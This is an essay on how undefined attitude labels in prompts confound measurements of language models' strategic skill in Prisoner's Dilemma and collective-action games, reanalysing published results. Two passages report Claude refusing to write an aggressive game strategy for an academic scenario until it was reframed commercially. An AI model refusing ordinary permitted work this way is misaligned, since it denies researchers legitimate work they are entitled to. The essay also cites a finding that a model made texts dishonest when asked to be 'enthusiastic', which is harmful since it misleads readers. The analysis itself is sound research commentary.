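# Attitude labels in prompts and the measurement of strategic capability in language models

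## Attitude labels in game tests of language models

An attitude label is a word in a prompt, such as "selfish", "aggressive" or "collective", that describes how a language model should behave. Researchers use these labels when they test language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) in games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome also depends on what others decide. A researcher describes the rules of a game, asks the model to play selfishly or collectively, and counts the points. Researchers then compare how much each model earns when asked to be selfish, or how well its group does when it is asked to be collective. The prompt often doesn't explain the label, so two models may interpret it differently.

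Researchers are interested in such tests because AI assistants act for their users and encounter other people's assistants. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of an online service with a cap on total requests. Each assistant can send as many requests as its user could want, or it can send fewer. If too many assistants send freely, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants cannot negotiate, and they decide too fast for anyone to approve each request, so the user gives a general instruction and the assistant makes the individual decisions. In a similar case that has already happened, programs collecting training data for language models knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

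### Social dilemmas

The shared service is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry. Two players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs (the row player's points come first), the game looks like this:

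| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it scores higher whatever the other player does. Yet two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2.5 points each per round, still less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

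In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous through Robert Axelrod, who in 1979 invited 14 scientists to submit programs for a tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. In a match, two programs would score 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected. Tit-for-tat averaged 504 and came first. It also won a second tournament with 63 programs.

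Tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after the other player has defected. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-ranked the programs of the first tournament by the number of opponents each had outscored. Tit-for-tat came last with no wins, and the program with the most wins had come eleventh on points. Across all 15 programs, they found no reliable relation between the two rankings. Whether tit-for-tat plays well therefore depends on whether the aim is to collect points or to beat the opponent.

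A player who knows that a round is the last has no future cooperation to lose by defecting. Axelrod let chance determine the length of the matches in his second tournament to weaken this effect, but language models are often told the length in tests. For example, the prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) state that there will be ten rounds and which round it is.

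### Three games for larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues use three games that extend the conflict to any number of players. In each game, $n$ players choose between cooperating (C) and defecting (D) in each of 20 rounds. Players learn how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. The number of players who cooperate in a round is $n_c$, and $\mathbf{1}_D$ equals 1 if the player in question defects and 0 if not.

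In the public goods game, cooperating means paying one unit into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor $k$, larger than 1 and smaller than $n$, and everybody gets an equal share of it:

$$\pi = \frac{k\,n_c}{n} + \mathbf{1}_D$$

Each unit put in the pot brings $k$ units to the group but only $k/n$ back to the player who contributed it, which is less than one unit. With six players and $k=2$, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If three contribute, they get 1 each and the three who kept their unit get 2 each.

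The collective risk dilemma has a threshold. At least $m$ players must contribute to prevent a disaster, and if they do, everyone receives a benefit $k$, including those who paid nothing:

$$\pi = \mathbf{1}_D + k\cdot\mathbf{1}_{n_c \ge m}$$

The original experiment, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reproduced, gave six people 40 euros each and ten rounds to collect 120 euros together. If they fell short, they risked losing whatever they had kept. Willis, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold $m$ at half the group and $k$ at 2. In a group of four, two contributors then earn 2 points each and the two free riders earn 3 each, while a lone contributor gets nothing. This dilemma is less strict than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player whose contribution would bring the group to the threshold does better by contributing (2 points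 against 1). The group's total is highest when exactly $m$ players contribute, because any further contribution is wasted. It is lowest when $m-1$ contribute, because all their contributions are lost and the group still misses the threshold.

In the common pool resource game, players harvest from a stock $S_t$ that can regrow, such as a forest. A cooperator takes half as much as a defector:

$$\pi_t = \frac{S_t}{2n}\,(1+\mathbf{1}_D)$$

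The stock starts at its ceiling, $k$. Each harvest leaves $S' = S_t\,n_c/(2n)$, which then grows to $S' + 2S'(1 - S'/k)$, up to the ceiling. If everyone cooperates, half the stock remains and grows back completely. If half the players defect, a full stock falls to five eighths of its size by the next round. If everyone defects in the same round, the stock falls to zero and never recovers. With $k = 4n$, as in the experiments, each player earns 40 points if everyone cooperates for twenty rounds, but only 4 points in the whole game if everyone defects in the first round. A group can earn at most 42 points per player, by cooperating for 19 rounds and all defecting in the last.

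In this third game, players preserve something by holding back, while in the other two they have to build something up. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) therefore pairs a common-pool game with a threshold game to test whether an effect of wording carries over from one kind of problem to the other. Willis, Zhao and colleagues score the group as a whole by adding up all players' points over all rounds and rescaling the sum so that 0 is the worst total the game allows and 1 is the best.

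### Two ways to put a model into a game

Researchers conventionally test a model one move at a time. The prompt gives the rules and the history so far, the model answers with one action, the researcher's program calculates the points, and a new prompt contains the result and a request for the next action. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) used this method to have OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play six rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects. Their attitude labels were short character sketches at the top of the prompt. A competitive player might be a "fiercely competitive athlete" who wants to win at any cost, and a selfish one a shrewd businessperson who looks for personal profit. They wrote three sketches for each attitude so that no result would depend on a single phrasing, and left the payoffs out so that the same sketches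 could be used in other games.

The same prompt later sets the goal of earning as much money as possible and asks for decisions that fit the role. The model has to work out how a ruthless trader or a selfless philanthropist would combine the two. Other tests give an objective but no character. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a prompt that says all players want to maximise their points, lists the earlier rounds, and asks for a single letter in reply.

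In the second method, strategy generation, the model writes a complete strategy in advance, which then becomes code that plays the game without further help from the model. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, with matches of 1,000 rounds. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with one of three "attitudes": aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The models first described each strategy in ordinary language. ChatGPT-4o then translated all the descriptions into Python, including Claude's, because the researchers did not want to measure programming skill. In the 2026 work, each model codes its own strategies but must still commit to a description before writing any code.

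There are good reasons to have a language model write a strategy instead of choosing one move at a time. A model that chooses move by move can miss patterns as simple as an opponent who mirrors it, so a low score may reflect poor reading of the game's history more than poor strategy. Researchers can also inspect a written strategy before anyone uses it. And they query the model once per strategy instead of once per round, which makes groups of hundreds of players practical. Willis, Zhao and colleagues generated 9,216 strategies from three models.

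In strategy generation, the attitude label also influences the model only once, while it writes the program that then plays every round against every opponent. A model that plays move by move processes the label again at every decision, so its interpretation could drift.

The central instruction in the 2026 prompts is a template with a gap:

> Design a [attitude] strategy

The researchers fill a blank in the prompt with an attitude label such as "selfish" or "collective". In the public goods game, the text before the label gives the actions, the payoff formula and some worked examples, and describes the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems. The text after it requests exact rules for when to cooperate, a plan for the first and last rounds, and a strategy that holds up against many kinds of opponent. The final request repeats the label and asks for a strategy that clearly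 fits that mindset. The prompt explains how a player's earnings are calculated but never states what the strategy should maximise, so only the label indicates what the model should aim for.

Generating a strategy does not require an attitude label. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a model write a Python program for 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the prompt states the goal as the largest total number of wins.

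### The worry about undefined words

In the limitations section of their February 2026 preprint, Willis, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the models the attitudes without definition, and that the differences they observed may therefore partly reflect interpretation. They had left the words open on purpose. Users of AI assistants give high-level directions and seldom precise specifications, so a test that leaves the interpretation to the model resembles real use. (A later version of the paper draws on four synonyms for each attitude, where the February version relied on one word.)

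To see what the worry amounts to, it helps to keep apart several things that all end up in one score.

A model's reading of an attitude label is the aim or manner of play it takes the label to mean. "Selfish" could mean collecting as many points as possible regardless of what the others get, finishing ahead of the others, or refusing to contribute. Neither the dictionary definition nor the rules of the game determine which meaning applies.

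Strategic capability is how well a model pursues a given aim when the outcome also depends on other players. A player's rank can depend on which aim is measured. In Axelrod's tournament, the same tit-for-tat program came first by one measure and last by another.

Disposition is how a model tends to play when no attitude is requested. Some models may lean towards cooperation even without a label, for instance because of their training. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between capabilities and "propensities", or systematic tendencies in behaviour, and argues that existing tests of propensities often confuse the two. In the paper's model, more capability always raises the chance of success on a task, but too much or too little of a propensity lowers it. The paper gives the example of a system that prefers red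 and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the system fail. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference will. Someone who saw only which answers were right or wrong could conclude that the system is bad at comparing numbers.

Attitude labels name several separate tendencies rather than points on a single scale from nice to nasty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperativeness as a tendency to prefer joint outcomes and competitiveness as a tendency to prefer relative advantage. It treats the two as separate, since a member of a sports team can be high on both. Altruism, described as valuing other players' gains, is a third scale. Prompting a model to be "competitive" therefore doesn't specify how cooperative it should be.

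The last term, confound, means a second cause that varies with the one being studied, so that its effect is credited to the cause being studied. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries, so someone who looked only at those two numbers might suspect that ice cream causes burglaries. In a game test, the researcher wants to attribute a difference in points to a difference in strategic capability. If the models also interpret the label differently, replacing one model with another changes both interpretation and capability, and the researcher cannot tell from the points alone which one caused the difference.

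If the question is which model earns more when a user types "be selfish", the model's interpretation of the instruction is part of the answer, because the user gets that interpretation along with the model's skill. Willis, Zhao and colleagues partly have this question in mind, and one of their analyses sets out to describe how each model interprets each instruction. But interpretation becomes a confound when someone uses the same points to measure how good a model is at strategy.

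### What depends on the answer

How a model interprets an attitude label can affect conclusions about which model is safer in a group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues propose that, before releasing a model, developers mix its collective and selfish strategies in different proportions and measure how the group's total payoff changes as the selfish share grows. If a model's groups still do well when most of the strategies are selfish, it may be because the model recognizes that selfish players can gain from sustained cooperation and writes strategies that sustain it. Or it may be because the model interprets "selfish" mildly and writes strategies that hardly try to exploit anyone. The difference matters to developers because, in the second case, the safety could disappear as soon as a user replaces the label with a plain request to earn as many points as possible, regardless of the harm to others.

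Comparing how well models exploit their opponents has the same weakness. Willis, Du and colleagues worry about skills that serve harmful as well as helpful ends, and ask whether some models write more effective aggressive strategies than others. A low score for aggressive play is reassuring if it means that the model cannot exploit its opponents, but much less so if the model took "aggressive" to mean defecting at every opportunity and would have exploited them patiently if prompted with a different word. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection tends to provoke retaliation and lose points.

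Both groups of researchers also simulate what happens when successful strategies spread. In the 2026 version, 512 simulated users copy the model and attitude of users who earn more, but cannot see the strategies those users' assistants run. Each model interprets the words that express the copied attitude in its own way. Such a forecast does not need to separate a model's interpretation of those words from its strategic skill, as long as real users keep typing the same undefined words.

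## How two readings of one word produce two scores

A word like "aggressive" becomes a score in five steps. The model interprets the label and works out a strategy that fits it. A language model turns the strategy description into code, the code plays against other programs, and the researcher adds up the points. Two models can differ at every step, but the results table has only one number for each model and label.

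### From label to score

Every model gets the same label in the same prompt, but the label's effect on the output depends on the model. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, call this effect the phrase's "operational semantics" and searched for cases where it differs from what people expect. For each phrase, they estimated which change to the model's internal representation of a plain prompt would have the same effect as adding the phrase. If two phrases correspond to similar changes, the model treats them as near-synonyms. They then asked human annotators, or a stronger language model standing in for them, which of these pairings a user would expect. When asked to be "enthusiastic", Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote more dishonest texts 97% of the time. Mistral 7B made texts more harassing when it edited them to be "witty".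 Both models are small and old, and newer ones may have fewer such gaps.

If a model interpreted a vague word differently each time, a large sample of strategies would show the range of interpretations. But Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often interpret a vague programming task the same way each time. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the task's tests required the largest integer. In one standard collection, models settled on a single wrong interpretation in about a tenth of the tasks. When the same tasks were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share could rise above half.

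Attitude labels may work the same way. Willis, Zhao and colleagues generated 512 strategies per model and attitude for each game, enough to measure the average result of a model's usual reading of the label quite precisely. But a larger sample wouldn't correct for that reading, and if the model rarely departs from it, the sample won't show that other readings were possible.

Once a model has interpreted the label, it needs strategic capability to anticipate retaliation and notice that nobody can punish a defection in the last round. Its disposition also affects the strategy it writes. Willis, Du and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote very similar strategies for "neutral" and "cooperative". They suggest that the models either have trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game or lean towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral. Claude also frequently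 refused, for reasons that have little to do with skill or the meaning of "aggressive", to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics who could share or hide their findings. It complied after the researchers moved the scenario to commercial engineering.

Translating a strategy into code can also change it. ChatGPT-4o had to interpret Claude's descriptions when it coded Claude's strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the later experiments, the researchers kept any program that ran, even if it contained strategic mistakes. Two of the published programs for the public goods game count cooperators differently. A typical "collective" strategy from Gemini keeps contributing while at least $n/k$ players cooperate, which is half the group when $k=2$. A typical one from GPT also requires half the group, but its code counts the player itself, while Gemini's counts only the other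 players. If a player and one other person contributed in a group of four, the GPT program contributes again and the Gemini program defects.

The opponents affect the score too. In the head-to-head comparisons of Willis, Du and colleagues, each model's aggressive strategies played against the same model's cooperative and neutral ones. A model that reads "cooperative" as "cooperate, but punish every defection" therefore makes its own aggressive strategies score worse. Finally, the score depends on what the researcher chooses to count, such as a player's own points or the group's total, and a model that was pursuing something else will tend to score badly.

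A gap between two models' scores for "aggressive" can therefore come from reading or from skill. Equal scores are no safer, because a difference in skill can cancel out a difference in reading. Even if we ignore disposition and coding, each score $s$ depends on two unknowns, the reading $r$ and the skill $c$:

$$s = f(r, c)$$

Testing more labels doesn't solve the problem, because each new label adds an unknown reading along with a new score. Even if a model is equally skilled under every label, five labels give us five scores and six unknowns, which are the five readings and the model's skill.

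### "Aggressive" in a thousand rounds

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 rounds, "aggressive" has at least three reasonable readings. An aggressive investor wants to make as much money as possible, so the model could maximise its own points. An aggressive competitor wants to win, so the model could maximise its lead over the opponent. An aggressive person can also be simply hostile, so the model could defect often and rarely make peace, no matter how many points it loses.

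Suppose the opponent is tit-for-tat, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who wants points should cooperate until the last round. An earlier defection earns 2 extra points, but tit-for-tat defects in the next round, which costs 3 points if the player goes straight back to cooperating. If the player keeps defecting instead, each further round brings 1 point where cooperation would have brought 3. In the last round there is no retaliation to fear, so the player defects. A hostile player might defect in all 1,000 rounds. The totals are:

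| Play against tit-for-tat | Own points | Average per round | Tit-for-tat's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 3,002 | 3.002 | 2,997 | 5 |
| Always defect | 1,004 | 1.004 | 999 | 5 |

The first player scores three times as many points as the second, but the two have the same lead over their opponent, tit-for-tat. If the aim is to hurt the opponent, the second player does much better, because it leaves tit-for-tat with a third of the points it gets against the first.

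To see what a player who cares only about the lead should do, we can replace each payoff with the difference between the two players' payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0 | −5 |
| **Defect** | +5 | 0 |

When each player's score is the difference between their points and the other player's, defecting is better by 5 points whatever the other player does, so it is dominant in each round. Defecting is also dominant in a single round with the ordinary payoffs, but players in a long game then have a reason to cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives them 3 points each and mutual defection only 1. With differences, both outcomes are worth 0, so the players have no common interest in cooperating.

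The table also shows that the player's final lead is the player's defections minus the opponent's, multiplied by 5. Tit-for-tat copies each defection one round later, so the two counts can differ by at most one, and only if the player defects in the last round. Every plan that ends with a defection therefore finishes exactly 5 points ahead, which is the largest possible lead against tit-for-tat. A player who cares only about the lead has no reason to prefer 3,002 points to 1,004. If the opponent is unknown, constant defection is attractive because it can never finish behind.

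Skill still matters under the lead reading. Some opponents forgive a single defection and retaliate only after two in a row. A player who defects in every odd round and in the last one defects 501 times without retaliation, averages 4.002 points and finishes 2,505 points ahead. Constant defection averages 1.008 points and finishes only 10 ahead. Against this opponent, a good player would do much the same thing whether it wanted points or a lead. Whether a test reveals a difference in reading therefore depends on the opponents.

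Willis, Du and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less adept than ChatGPT-4o at writing effective aggressive strategies. With their basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points per round against its own cooperative strategies, which averaged 1.55. Claude's aggressive strategies averaged 1.42 against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.41. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies therefore earned more points and had a larger lead (0.54 against 0.01), while Claude's held their opponents to a slightly lower score. When a second prompt style had each model criticise and revise its strategy, the scores were 2.57 to 2.53 for ChatGPT-4o and 2.18 to 2.10 for Claude, so ChatGPT-4o earned more but Claude had the larger lead. Both of these leads are tiny, and against neutral strategies ChatGPT-4o's lead was larger.

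So a lead reading alone doesn't explain Claude's results with the basic prompt. A hostile reading fits better, since Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated with the cooperative ones only 15% of the time. But strategies written to score points would produce the same pattern if they allowed for too little retaliation.

Willis, Du and colleagues also noticed that Claude's strategies often compare their running total with the opponent's, while ChatGPT-4o's do not. This suggests that Claude was trying to win, but a player who only wants points could also compare totals to detect exploitation, because a player is behind in this game exactly when the opponent has defected more often.

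### "Collective" in small and large groups

A difference in reading can also look like a failure to cope with large groups. Take a single round of the public goods game with $k=2$, so that a contributed unit doubles and everyone gets an equal share. Suppose a model reads "collective" as an instruction to give some weight $a$ to each other player's payoff, where its own payoff has a weight of 1. With $a=0$ it cares only about itself, and with $a=1$ it tries to maximise the group's total. (Psychologists study such weights in people under the name social value orientation.)

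Contributing costs the player one unit and returns $k/n$ of it. Each of the other $n-1$ players also gets $k/n$. The player should therefore contribute if

$$\frac{k}{n} - 1 + a\,(n-1)\,\frac{k}{n} > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a > \frac{n-k}{k(n-1)}.$$

What the other players do makes no difference, because each contribution adds the same amount whatever the others put in. Now take two models, one that reads "collective" as $a=0.4$ and one that reads it as $a=0.6$. Willis, Zhao and colleagues used groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players to see how each model's strategies fare together. In groups of these sizes, the two models would behave as follows:

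| Players | Weight needed | Model with $a=0.4$ | Model with $a=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | contributes | contributes |
| 16 | 0.47 | keeps its unit | contributes |
| 64 | 0.49 | keeps its unit | contributes |
| 256 | 0.50 | keeps its unit | contributes |

The weight needed rises towards $1/k$, or 0.5, but never reaches it, so the model with $a=0.6$ contributes in groups of any size. The model with $a=0.4$ is indifferent in a group of six and stops contributing in anything larger. If each model plays only with copies of itself, both score a perfect 1 in groups of four, but in groups of 16 or more the first still scores 1 and the second scores 0. Each model correctly solved the problem as it understood it in every group. They differed only in how much weight they took "collective" to give each of the other players, and that difference didn't affect their scores in small groups. Anyone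 looking at these scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second model can't handle cooperation at scale.

The threshold can be derived from the selfishness level of a game, defined in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011). The paper models concern for the group by adding a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ that makes the best outcome for the group stable, meaning that no player can gain by deviating from it alone. For the public goods game, it is $(1-k/n)/(k-1)$. Because the group's total includes the player's own payoff, the equivalent weight on each other player's payoff is $a = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which gives the formula above.

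Cooperation can also get easier as a group grows. Apt and Schäfer also analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma for many players, in which cooperating costs the player $c$ and gives every other player a benefit $b$. A player with weight $a$ cooperates if $a > c/(b(n-1))$, a threshold that falls as the number of players $n$ rises. If the benefit is twice the cost, a player with $a=0.1$ defects in a group of four and cooperates in a group of 64. The same mild reading of "collective" would therefore look like a success at scale in this game, but a failure in the other.

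A model could also give weight to the group's average payoff instead of each player's payoff. Apt and Schäfer show that the different formulations of altruism can be converted into each other, but the conversion for the average depends on the number of players. With $k=2$, even a model that puts 10% of its weight on its own payoff and 90% on the group's average contributes only in groups of up to ten players and is indifferent at eleven, because a single contribution hardly changes the average of a large group.

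Language models may not calculate with a weight at all, and in a game of 20 rounds they can base their contributions on what others did. But the alternative explanation could still apply to real results. In the February version of their paper, Willis, Zhao and colleagues wrote that complex scenarios require highly capable reasoning models for good outcomes, and noted that only Claude's collective strategies achieved the best outcome in the common pool game at every group size. In that game, too, each player gets a smaller share of what restraint preserves as the group grows, so a model with a milder reading of "collective" could fall short in large groups without being worse at strategy.

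### What users get

In reply, Willis, Zhao and colleagues make the good point that real users also give vague directions and leave the model to fill in the rest. So they want to study how the model writes the strategy, including any biases it brings to the task. If they defined "selfish" precisely in the prompt, they would learn how models respond to an instruction that few users would write.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) provides evidence that leaving requirements out of a prompt can be sensible. Its experiment used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. The prompts contained only some of the requirements, and automatic checks measured whether the models met the others anyway. The models often guessed what was missing, though inconsistently. Putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because models have trouble following long and complex instructions. But unspecified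 behaviour was more likely to get worse when developers updated the model. A measurement of what users get from the word "selfish" may therefore be out of date after the next update.

Philosophers and psychologists call a test ecologically valid if it resembles the situations in which people will use the ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a model that will mostly judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are positive. A good test of that model would contain many such reviews. By this standard, undefined labels are a strength, but the rest of the prompt is less realistic. A real user wouldn't supply a payoff formula, and would probably just ask the assistant to get the data as fast as it can. To measure the performance users get, researchers would ideally collect instructions from real users.

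The reply works for the claim "this is what users get when they type this word", but not for "this model is more capable", at least if "capable" means good at strategy, because the reading of the word remains a confound even when the prompt is realistic.

The same test can be valid for a claim about the results of a vague request but not for a claim about strategic skill. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure, and these are different phenomena. The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed an account of validity in 1989 that fits this case. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains that it considers the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement with its interpretation and use. Going from "Claude's aggressive strategies earned less"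 to "Claude is less adept at aggressive strategies" requires the assumption that both models were trying to earn points, which a report on what users got doesn't need.

The model may also not do what a user meant by "aggressive," and the average score doesn't measure whether it did. A user who wanted to beat a competitor may find a low score acceptable.

### Is understanding an instruction part of capability?

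One could go further than Willis, Zhao and colleagues and argue that interpreting a prompt is not separate from capability, because working out what a user means is itself a capability. We would think less of a human assistant who needed a definition of every word.

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". (The quotation marks are theirs, and they don't assume that language models are agents.) A model that read "aggressive" as "hostile" wasn't trying to earn as many points as possible, so its low score is only weak evidence that it can't. The same score may count against it if the capability in question is doing what a user means by "aggressive". Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model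 that cannot create malware itself. A test with undefined labels comes closer to measuring what people can do with a model.

Other researchers treat understanding as one of several abilities a task depends on. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, calls a model's ordinary performance on a task its natural capability. Its intrinsic capability is its performance when researchers supply the correct answers to the steps the task depends on. If we treat interpreting a label as such a step, a test with an undefined label measures something like natural capability. Intrinsic capability would be how well the model plays once it is told the right aim. Both are real capabilities, and a model can be better at one than the other.

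We can credit a model with understanding an instruction only if some readings of it are better than others. With "enthusiastic", some clearly are. Hardly anyone who asks for an enthusiastic article wants a dishonest one, so a model that writes a dishonest article has misunderstood the request. With "aggressive", sensible people could disagree about whether the player should collect points or beat the opponent, so a model that chooses either has not made a mistake. "Selfish" is between these two cases. A selfish player can reasonably ignore what happens to others, but it is hard to defend a reading under which the player gives up its own points for no gain.

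A capable assistant that couldn't tell which meaning the user intended might ask. The strategy prompts don't allow this, because they request a complete strategy in a single answer. A model that recognises the ambiguity still has to pick a reading, and it will get the same score as a model that doesn't recognise it.

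## What models did when given one undefined word

The January 2025 study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Willis, Du and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both, but the study is still useful because its tables list how often the strategies cooperated and how many points they earned. We can use these figures to check its conclusion about skill against the different readings of "aggressive".

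### Three words and three prompt styles

The two models each wrote 25 strategies for each of the labels "aggressive", "cooperative" and "neutral" in each of three prompt styles, for a total of 450. The Default prompt described the game in game-theory terms and asked for a strategy. In the Refine style, the model listed the weaknesses of its Default strategy and rewrote it. The Prose style hid the game in a story, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade rules, and asked for a general plan. The model learned about the actual game only after writing this plan, which it then converted into a strategy.

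The 75 strategies from one model and one prompt style all played each other, and the researchers repeated this tournament 20 times. With the Default prompt, the strategies cooperated in the following share of rounds:

| Strategy | Opponent | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 30% | 21% |
| Aggressive | Cooperative | 26% | 15% |
| Aggressive | Neutral | 28% | 18% |
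| Cooperative | Aggressive | 37% | 16% |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | Aggressive | 42% | 17% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 99% | 99% |

Both models wrote clearly different strategies for "aggressive" than for the other two words. Aggressive strategies usually opened with a defection, while cooperative and neutral ones usually opened with cooperation and then roughly followed tit-for-tat.

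The full paper leaves open whether the models confused "neutral" with "cooperative" or leaned towards cooperation anyway. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), the short conference version, covers only ChatGPT-4o and gives only the second explanation. But tit-for-tat is a sensible reading of both words. It is cooperative because it never defects first, and neutral because it treats others as they treat it. A model with no cooperative leaning could have written the same strategies. Measuring disposition would have required a prompt with no attitude label, and "neutral" is one.

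### Was Claude less adept at aggression?

The Prose prompt complicates the scores that led Willis, Du and colleagues to call Claude "less adept" at aggression. These are the average points per round against each model's own cooperative strategies in all three styles:

| Prompt style | Model | Aggressive | Cooperative | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | ChatGPT-4o | 2.09 | 1.55 | 0.54 |
| Default | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
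| Refine | ChatGPT-4o | 2.57 | 2.53 | 0.04 |
| Refine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.18 | 2.10 | 0.08 |
| Prose | ChatGPT-4o | 2.29 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| Prose | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.24 | 2.02 | 0.22 |

With the Default prompt, Claude trailed on both points and lead. Its aggressive strategies finished slightly behind neutral ones, with 1.44 points to 1.47, while ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat neutral ones by 2.26 to 1.55. Claude may have been trying to win, since it tended to compare running totals, but if so, it did not succeed.

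If "aggressive" means hostile, the ranking is reversed, since Claude's aggressive strategies defected against cooperative ones in 85% of rounds and ChatGPT-4o's in 74%.

We can combine the two tables to see what happened in these matches. Suppose the aggressive player cooperates in a share $p$ of rounds, its opponent in a share $q$, and both at once in a share $x$. With the usual payoffs, the aggressive player's average is then

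$$1 - p + 4q - x.$$

For ChatGPT-4o, $p$ is 0.26, $q$ is 0.37 and the average is 2.09, so $x$ is 0.13. The rest follows by subtraction. Because the published figures are rounded, the shares are approximate:

| What happened in a round | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 13% | 5% |
| Only the aggressive player defected | 24% | 11% |
| Only the cooperative player defected | 13% | 10% |
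| Both defected | 50% | 74% |

Claude's aggressive strategies spent about three quarters of the match in mutual defection, where each player gets 1 point. Willis, Du and colleagues similarly explain that Claude had a stronger bias towards defection, which made its opponents defect more too. This bias is consistent with both a hostile reading of "aggressive" and poor foresight.

The opponents also differed. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressive ones 16% of the time, almost exactly as often as the aggressive ones cooperated with them. Tit-for-tat would also match its opponent's rate of cooperation, and no strategy can finish more than 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat in a match. Claude's aggressive strategies could therefore gain almost no lead, while ChatGPT-4o's played against more forgiving opponents. The difference in leads partly reflects the strategies each model produced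 for the word "cooperative". The difference in opponents doesn't explain Claude's low scores, though, because a player can earn about 3 points per round from tit-for-tat by cooperating with it.

Results from a noisy version of the game also suggest that Claude's cooperative strategies were strict. In this version, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. Two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points per round. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25, because every accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 against each other, while Claude's averaged 2.07, which is worse than tit-for-tat. A strict reading of "cooperative" might account for some of this, but Claude's neutral strategies averaged 2.31 against each other. No obvious reading of the word implies that cooperative players should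 cooperate less successfully than neutral ones, so this looks more like a real weakness in strategy.

The Prose prompt provides the best evidence that Claude did not generally lack skill at aggression. It used the same undefined word but began with a story. With this prompt, ChatGPT-4o's advantage over Claude in points against cooperative strategies shrank from 0.67 to 0.05, and Claude's lead was as large as ChatGPT-4o's. So Claude could write aggressive strategies that earned nearly as much as ChatGPT-4o's. In their discussion, Willis, Du and colleagues accordingly claim that ChatGPT-4o has greater capacity only when prompts use game-theoretic language.

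We can't attribute the improvement to reading alone, because the Prose prompt also made the models plan in two stages, which may have helped Claude think. The researchers had also replaced the academic scenario that Claude often refused with stories it would accept. With 25 strategies per word, a gap as small as 0.05 could easily change in another batch.

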